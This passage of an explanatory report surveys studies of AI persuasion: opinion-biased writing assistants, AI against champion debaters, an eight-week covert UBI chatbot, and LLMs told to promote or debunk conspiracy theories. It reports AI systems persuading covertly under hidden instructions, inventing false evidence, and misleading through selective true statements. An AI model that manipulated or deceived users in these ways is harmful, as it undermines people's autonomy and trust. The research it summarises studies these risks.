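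Even if the effect is confirmed, it might not carry over to a public forum, where most people would probably skip a seven-minute conversation beforehand. In the experiment, everyone in a group had prepared in the same way. One well-prepared person in an unprepared group might raise the standard of the discussion or be talked over.

### When suggestions carry an opinion

Argyle and colleagues argue that their assistant respected people's agency because people could edit or refuse every suggestion. However, experiments with biased writing assistants show that this freedom does not prevent an assistant from influencing its users.

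Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second, and they could accept its suggestions word by word. The researchers had instructed the model, without telling participants, to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. At first, its suggestions shifted to match the views of writers who strongly argued the opposite, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the assigned side.

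*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. Jakesch and colleagues, who ran the experiment, call this latent persuasion because it works by making some views easier to express than others. They deliberately used a strong bias and a topic on which few people have fixed views, so the experiment doesn't show how ordinary assistants affect opinions.

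A follow-up paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended the finding to harder topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported in March 2026. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The same suggestions had less effect when people only read them as a fixed text, so writing with them must add to their influence. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

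The failure of warnings matters because labels and warnings are the simplest protection an operator can offer. People may not be able to use them, since a suggestion for the next few words rarely looks like an attempt to persuade. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another reason, though the study did not isolate the cause experimentally. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could choose only from those the biased assistant showed them. Suppose Priya has opinions about both the shops and the children's safety. An assistant that keeps suggesting sentences about the shops can make her post one-sided without changing either opinion. Whoever writes ArgumentBot's list has the same kind of influence.

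These assistants proposed new content, whereas a rephrasing assistant should keep the writer's meaning. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested whether LLMs can do that in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). They gave nine models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics and told them to write or improve a post while preserving its voice and meaning. Software then estimated how strongly each text was for or against the topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models shifted texts in favour of gun control and against atheism, among other biases.

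The measure may exaggerate the political bias. Posts improved by one of the models, Gemma 3, were more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and to every other topic except atheism. Some of the shift may therefore come from the upbeat tone of LLM prose, which can sound favourable whatever the topic. However, the bias also changed predictably when the researchers added a political viewpoint to the instructions, and a conservative viewpoint could reverse the shift towards supporting abortion. An operator could add such a viewpoint without users seeing it.

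This makes one of Argyle and colleagues' tests less reassuring. They compared the topics of messages before and after rewording and found no significant difference, but a message about background checks can stay on topic and still become slightly more favourable to them.

### How small edits could add up

A slight shift in one post hardly matters, but an assistant on a large platform would edit millions. LinkedIn offered AI rewriting of posts for more than two years before withdrawing it. To estimate the combined effect, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see around them:

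new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they see

Here λ is a person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. The assistant changes posts before others see them. In the simplest version, it turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the opinion it pulls posts towards and m is the share of the writer's own opinion that the assistant keeps.

Suppose everyone in a town starts at 0.5 on closing Market Street, and the assistant pulls towards 0.8 with m = 0.9. Editing a post once moves it from 0.50 to 0.53. But readers shift a little towards that post, the assistant edits their next posts too, and the process continues until opinions settle at

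x = [0.5λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

If λ is 0.2, so that people are easily influenced, opinions settle at 0.586, a shift of 0.086, which is almost three times as large as that of a single edit. If λ is 0.5, opinions settle at 0.527, and the shift is slightly smaller than that of a single edit.

Whether a network amplifies the bias therefore depends on how much people listen to each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on data from real social networks and found that small biases could lead to much larger shifts in average opinion. These results come from a model, and no experiment has shown that rewriting posts shifts opinion this much on a real platform. The model also leaves out events, news and people who notice that the rewriting changed their meaning.

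### Whose words they are

Even when an assistant preserves people's opinions exactly, their messages may feel less authentic to them. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people wrote *counterspeech*, which means replies to harmful or misleading posts, in response to posts that were sceptical of vaccines. Those who had any of three forms of AI help rated their replies as more effective but less authentic than people who wrote alone rated theirs. Only people who wrote with the AI without any guidance gave significantly lower ratings for how well the message reflected their real thoughts, which suggests that how an assistant involves the writer matters. These are the writers' own ratings, so they do not show whether the replies worked better on readers.

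Writers may also begin to sound alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) studied this in descriptions of everyday culture. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), it found that AI suggestions led Indian authors to describe their festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. In a political discussion, an assistant could similarly remove the details that show where an opinion comes from. For example, a shopkeeper might write that she sold four loaves on the Saturday when the road was dug up, and the assistant could change this to "I have concerns about the economic impact on local businesses".

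People like having their arguments restated because it shows that someone has listened. But GPT-3 could restate a partner's argument for a sender who had barely read it. If such assistants became common, people might stop taking a restatement as a sign of attention.

Asking a question avoids this problem. Li and colleagues suggest that a platform such as Reddit could ask people a 30-second version of their questions before they post. For instance, it could ask Owen what he thinks Ruth is worried about and let him write the answer himself. They did not test anything that short, and many users would probably skip it. But if Owen answered, Ruth would know he had read her post.

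## AI against expert persuaders, and eight weeks of covert persuasion

Two experiments from 2026 produced different but compatible results on how far a chatbot can change political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reported that a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks barely changed them. The first team paid people to discuss a policy, while the second let people talk about whatever they liked and told the chatbot to wait for an opportunity to persuade them.

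### Champion debaters against chatbots

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Software then paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader. The two exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, and the person then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human.

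The AI persuaders were LLMs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with instructions to persuade by supplying information. The human persuaders came from four groups:

- The laypeople were ordinary members of a website for paid research.
- The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks to persuade strangers.
- The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.
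- The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy positions.

In the three expert groups, the best persuader could win £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their shift | AI's lead over them |
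|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems changed people's views about one and a half times as much as the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. Even the best human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

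The set-up put the humans at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop them from using AI-written text, and nobody could type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could work faster. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the results provide little evidence of how persuasive friends, doctors or a neighbour like Priya would be.

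### Why the AI won

Debaters took an average of 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

Forty-three debaters first returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them argue against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

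The researchers then limited the AI to replies of about 55 words, each taking about 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, which rules out a lead close to the unrestricted AI's 4.1 points. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the restricted or unrestricted version, the experiment shows that the restriction caused the loss. It does not show whether length or speed mattered more, since both were limited at once.

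Hackenburg and colleagues think the decisive factor is the number of checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slow one about 12. Across 13 sets of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effects. But the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and one comparison does not fit their explanation. If 1.6 extra claims amounted to a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slow AI with its 12. Either the debaters made up for the missing claims in some other way, or having to be brief also made the AI leave out other things, such as the explanations that make a claim convincing.

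### Donations, and opinions months later

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate and persuaded donors to give more.

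A donation is better evidence than a rating because it costs the donor money. But the amounts were small, and people were giving away money they had just received. The experiment doesn't show that an AI could get someone to sign up for a monthly payment, let alone change a vote.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed people from all four experiments again. Among the 2,782 who rated their policy positions a second time, five to ten months after the conversation, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

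It is remarkable that a single chat still had some influence after that long. The lasting effect also rules out the possibility that people had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. But a campaign needs people to hold an opinion on polling day, and by these figures a conversation in spring would have about a seventh of the effect of one on the eve of an autumn election.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

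Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search, voice input and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a covert agent. Its hidden instructions told it to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing something like jobs, money or taxes.
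- A control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without these instructions.
- The remaining 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

The researchers chose UBI to give the covert agent a good chance of persuading people, because few Americans have a firm opinion on it and it has some connection with many everyday subjects.

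| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

An effect of 0.034 means that a randomly chosen person who had used the covert agent would be further towards the agent's side than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 51% of the time. After the open conversation, the figure would be about 60%.

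The open conversation persuaded people even though they noticed the attempt. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than an unrelated chat on whether the assistant was trying to persuade them.

### How often the topic came up

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI. After five weeks, only a third had, although participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of UBI. The agent brought it up in about 3.4% of conversations.

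Other political topics would have given it even fewer opportunities. Immigration made up 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

Velez and colleagues stress how rarely persuasive conversations happen, but rarity explains less than half of the covert agent's weak effect. The share of people who heard the agent argue its side was 51 percentage points higher among those assigned to it. If the people it reached had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average shift for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual shift was less than a fifth of that, and dividing it by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of 0.07 standard deviations on the people the agent reached.

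One reason is that the agent's arguments were short. The sentences that mentioned UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repetition didn't help much either. Velez and colleagues used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the agent. The third with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

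The other reason is that the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but measured the covert effect when some people's last covert argument was weeks old. To compare the two fairly, we would need to know how long the open conversation's effect lasted, which nobody knows. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

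In an earlier pilot on the same platform, researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid people to discuss social media with it. Compared with a balanced version, this chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at the time and 0.10 three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the effect was 0.03 and no longer significant. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.21 after three weeks and 0.06 after nine, when it would be hard to distinguish from the covert effect.

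To get a bigger effect, a company could tell its chatbot to argue more often or at greater length, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it (all differences between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations). They did not use it less during the eight weeks. The consent form had told participants that they might see persuasive material, so ordinary users could be less alert. Velez and colleagues changed only the instructions, but a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or feed it biased sources.

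### From one conversation to a whole town

An impressive effect per conversation can become a negligible one in the population, because most people never have the conversation:

shift in the population = share of people reached × average shift among those reached

Suppose the 20,000 adults in Ruth's town will vote on closing Market Street. Her campaign has a chatbot that raises support by 20 percentage points among people who talk to it for 15 minutes, and 2% of adults are willing to do that. Across the town, the chatbot raises support by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, or 80 votes, which drops to 40 votes if half the effect fades by the day of the vote. A leaflet that raises support by 1 point among the 75% of adults who read it adds 0.75 points, or 150 votes.

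To get more votes, the campaign could improve the chatbot or get more people to talk to it. Making the chatbot 50% more persuasive would bring 120 votes instead of 80, before any fading. Getting 10% of adults to talk to it, rather than 2%, would bring 400. That assumes the additional people are as easy to persuade as the first 2%. This is uncertain because people who volunteer for a political chat may be either unusually open-minded or unusually committed.

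There are few good figures for the share of people such a chatbot could reach. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports second-hand that 73 out of 8,000 people, or under 1%, were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 0.5% for the share of American conversations with Claude that concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026.

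However, the share of people who discuss an election can be larger than the share of conversations about it. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each had a 0.5% chance of being about an election, about a third of such users would discuss the election at least once. The true share should be lower, because a small number of enthusiasts probably account for many of these conversations, but it could still be far above 0.5%.

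### The dispute over real-world influence

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that an LLM campaign would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the messages costs almost nothing, so most of the expense must come from reaching people, which AI does not make much cheaper. A saving of a quarter to a half would interest campaign managers, but it would not transform campaigning.

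Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so if the study results carried over to the real world, we should see the effects there. He finds "no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion with less confidence, writing that AI probably does not out-persuade professionals in the real world but that this is surprisingly difficult to know. Linch also counts building relationships and capturing attention as persuasion, and a 14-minute text chat with a paid stranger does not test either of them.

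The main evidence on the other side comes from real election campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters talk to chatbots that supported one of the leading candidates. In the United States, about six minutes with a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* reports shifts of up to 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior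 member of the team, told AFP that roughly one in ten people in Canada and Poland switched the candidate they would vote for.

These experiments answer the objection that chatbots can only move opinions on obscure policies, but not Simon's objection, because the researchers recruited the voters and assigned them a conversation. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not occur in real political environments. The switches between candidates were intentions stated right after the chat, when its effect was probably strongest. According to Scientific American, though, many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

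Tadepalli's argument has a different weakness, because the effects he is looking for would be hard to see. An election happens once, with no control group, and a campaign that used covert agents would have no reason to publish the results. Suppose bots had moved one voter in a hundred in a recent election. Polls are off by more than that, so nobody could have detected the shift in the result. The experiment by Velez and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,500 people and still could not exclude a 3.7-percentage-point shift in support for the monthly payment, and a shift that size would decide many close elections. Field tests could do better, but they are rare, and the best-known one, on Reddit, used covert bots on people who had not consented. The missing evidence does count against enormous effects, since a technology that moved 21% of voters would have been hard to overlook.

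*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between LLMs and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the LLMs persuaded about as well as the humans did. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the LLMs, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This doesn't contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, because the meta-analysis's search for studies ended in May 2025, the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in seven of the comparisons people read a single message instead of having a conversation.

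The 12 results also vary widely around the average, and chance does not explain about three quarters of that variation. Tadepalli attributes most of it to the model, the format and the topic, and says this is why the newest models pull ahead in live conversation. The meta-analysis supports the claim about conversation but not the one about newer models. When Hölbling and colleagues considered all three factors together, the old GPT-3 models came out more persuasive than the GPT-4 models, and the Claude models less persuasive than either. They warn that an analysis estimating six numbers from 12 results can easily produce nonsense, so it is best not to draw conclusions from it either way.

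The sceptics' case depends on AI persuasion continuing to reach few people, and that could change. Campaigns in the United States send billions of text messages every election cycle, including to people who would never open a chatbot to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns already use AI to carry on the conversation when a voter replies, and social media users now call chatbots into public arguments. Velez and colleagues are sceptical about covert persuasion, but they also expect more opportunities for it as people use chatbots in more of their daily lives.

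Wider access would help both sides. If the shopkeepers ran a chatbot as good as Ruth's and reached the same people, the two chatbots' effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that supply the models, since they decide which positions a model will argue for.

The most useful number in this dispute would be the share of voters who reply to an unsolicited message from a campaign's chatbot and keep talking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as uncertain whether people would hold long, information-dense discussions outside an experiment. A campaign could measure this quite easily by messaging a random selection of voters, counting the replies and polling everyone afterwards, including those who never answered.

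### Losing an argument to a faster speaker

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, an AI that supplies true facts about a policy is persuading people, no matter how quickly it writes. The covert agent for UBI is harder to classify, because its users could inspect each reason it gave but could not know that it was instructed to give reasons for only one side.

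Deliberation requires the listener to weigh the speaker's reasons. The unrestricted AI made nearly six checkable claims per reply. Suppose a chatbot sends Ruth six reasons to keep Market Street open, and she has time to answer only two before it sends six more. In the admissibility test that the Kabul agent used, an unanswered argument always stands, so four of the first six would stand without having been tested against an objection. The exchange would also fail the standard of equality, since the chatbot would have far more opportunity to speak.

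There is some evidence that people are more easily persuaded by an AI because they argue with it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a question such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino explains that many people think of an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. This reluctance removes the back-and-forth that Mercier and Sperber's theory relies on. It cannot fully explain the AI's lead over the debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human, though many may have guessed from the speed of the replies.

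About 14% of the AI's effect remained after several months, compared with about 5% of the humans'. Opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, so Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI had not simply overwhelmed people. The comparison is weak because the humans' remaining effect was too small to measure precisely, and their true share could be higher than the AI's.

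People also seem to value how much the AI writes. When the researchers slowed it down, people rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, with both ratings falling by about 12 points out of 100. Limiting length and speed would therefore make the exchange more equal but, if the AI's information is correct, less informative. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, uses Habermas's phrase "unforced force of the better argument" to describe the ideal, and adds that it works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot instructed to argue for one position does not provide that, even if it is slowed down.

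Opinion ratings cannot show whether people weighed what they read. The transcripts could, if someone counted how many of the AI's claims people answered in the fast and slow versions, or scored people's messages for respect toward counterarguments. Only Hackenburg and colleagues can do this. They have published 24 example conversations, but the UK AI Security Institute does not allow them to share the rest, partly because transcripts marked with how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train more persuasive models.

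## Chatbots told to argue for true and for false claims

If accurate and inaccurate claims persuade people about equally well, arguing with a chatbot will not necessarily bring people closer to the truth. Researchers have tested this mainly with conspiracy theories, which explain events as the result of a secret plot. Most popular ones are false, so it is fairly clear which side the evidence supports.

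### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes, while a control group talked to it about something else. Belief, rated from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. A follow-up two months after the first experiment found no sign that the effect had faded. The result suggested that earlier rebuttals had simply been too general, whereas influential theories held that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs.

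In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the article. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

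The finding therefore looks sound, but the chatbot always argued for the better-supported side. It might have succeeded because its evidence was good, or because it could argue fluently for anything.

### The same model on both sides

To separate these explanations, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had LLMs argue for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75. They were then randomly assigned to talk with an LLM that either promoted the theory or debunked it. The LLM's instructions allowed it to invent evidence in all but the third experiment. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

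| Experiment and model | Rise in belief after promotion | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| 3: GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| 4: Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

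In the first two experiments, debunking had no detectable advantage over arguing for false claims. The 95% confidence intervals allow debunking an advantage of at most 1 point in the first and 3.6 points in the second. There was no control group, so a general drift in belief could have inflated one effect and reduced the other. But belief in the control groups of the 2024 study fell by only 1% and 3%, so the drift was probably small.

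Debunking did produce more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds drastically. The scale could also explain part of the difference, because the average starting point was 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

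### Trust and correction

People liked the misleading version better than the debunking version. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), found it more collaborative, and said it gave them more new information. They did not find it more biased. Their trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after talking to the misleading version and by 0.37 points after talking to the debunking version. One sentence in the paper reports better ratings for the debunking version across all four experiments, but this conflicts with the results of the individual experiments and with the paper's discussion.

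People probably preferred the promoting chatbot partly because it agreed with them. They had picked theories they half believed, which it supported and the debunking chatbot disputed. Whatever the reason, users' impressions of a chatbot are a poor guide to its accuracy. People who already trusted AI more were also easier to persuade, while their politics made no reliable difference.

Corrections worked well. Afterwards, everyone who had heard the case for a theory read that the AI might have used false information and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government controls behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

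However, the conditions for correction were ideal. The correction came within minutes, and the second chatbot had the whole transcript, including the first chatbot's hidden instructions. Someone misled by a covert agent would usually have neither advantage.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants imagined writing a public social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking lowered the proportion who would post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the proportion who would post against it by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect. The proportion who would post in support rose by less than 9 points after a conversation with Claude or Grok, and neither rise quite reached statistical significance, although belief had risen by more than 20 points on its scale.

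Debunking changed what people said they would post even when it did not lower their belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues think people are cautious about sharing something that may be false, partly because it could harm their reputation. If people behave this way on real platforms, a debunking agent would change a public thread more than a promoting one would. But the experiment measured only intentions, and people can still vote based on a belief they are too embarrassed to post.

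### Accurate claims only

In the exploratory third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of promotion fell by more than 60%, while debunking worked about as well as before.

The instruction made GPT-4o less effective at promoting theories in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try, often because the accurate facts it listed were evidence against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's effect. Each accounts for roughly half of the loss, although Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute most of it to the conversations where GPT-4o did not try.

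Promotion kept some of its effect because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements, known as paltering. Suppose a rumour in Ruth's town claims that the council wants to close Market Street to enrich the mayor's brother. A chatbot could truthfully report that the brother manages the car park behind the shops, that more people used it during last year's roadworks, and that councillors discussed the closure in private. It could leave out that he earns a fixed salary and that the council discusses all road contracts in private. A fact-checker would find no errors. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two experiments, promotion still raised belief by about 11 points.

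GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly refused to promote conspiracies even though its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined to argue in another 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. A capable model can therefore have safeguards that favour the truth. But Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instruction to promote conspiracies in 88% to 97% of conversations, so an operator who wanted to mislead people could have picked one of them.

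### More claims, and more false ones

Most political arguments are about policies, and both sides usually have some good arguments. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 LLMs, which argued for one of 707 policy positions. They compared several ways of making an LLM more persuasive. The table shows the gain from each in points on a 100-point scale.

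| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the initial training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training (March 2025 and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, in open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |

Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, made more difference than size. Even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only an estimated 3.2 points.

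The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest estimate. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Groups with modest resources can therefore use such methods, and they can also avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

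The most effective changes also tended to increase the number of checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a similar pattern when AI systems competed with champion debaters. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, was less effective than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

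Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its newer post-training also made it 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot they tested. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. A user would get roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also roughly 16 accurate ones instead of five.

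The inaccurate claims seem to be a by-product of chatbots producing so much information, not the reason they persuade. For a given total number of claims, chatbots that made more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. Telling chatbots to make information up did not make them more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates, but inaccuracy again did not predict greater persuasion. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

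This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiment in which banning false claims removed much of the chatbot's effect. The results may differ because a chatbot can find plenty of true facts for either side of most policy questions, so it would lose little if it could not make false claims. It can find far fewer true facts to support a false conspiracy theory. The two studies used different instructions, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

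### Settled facts, open questions and values

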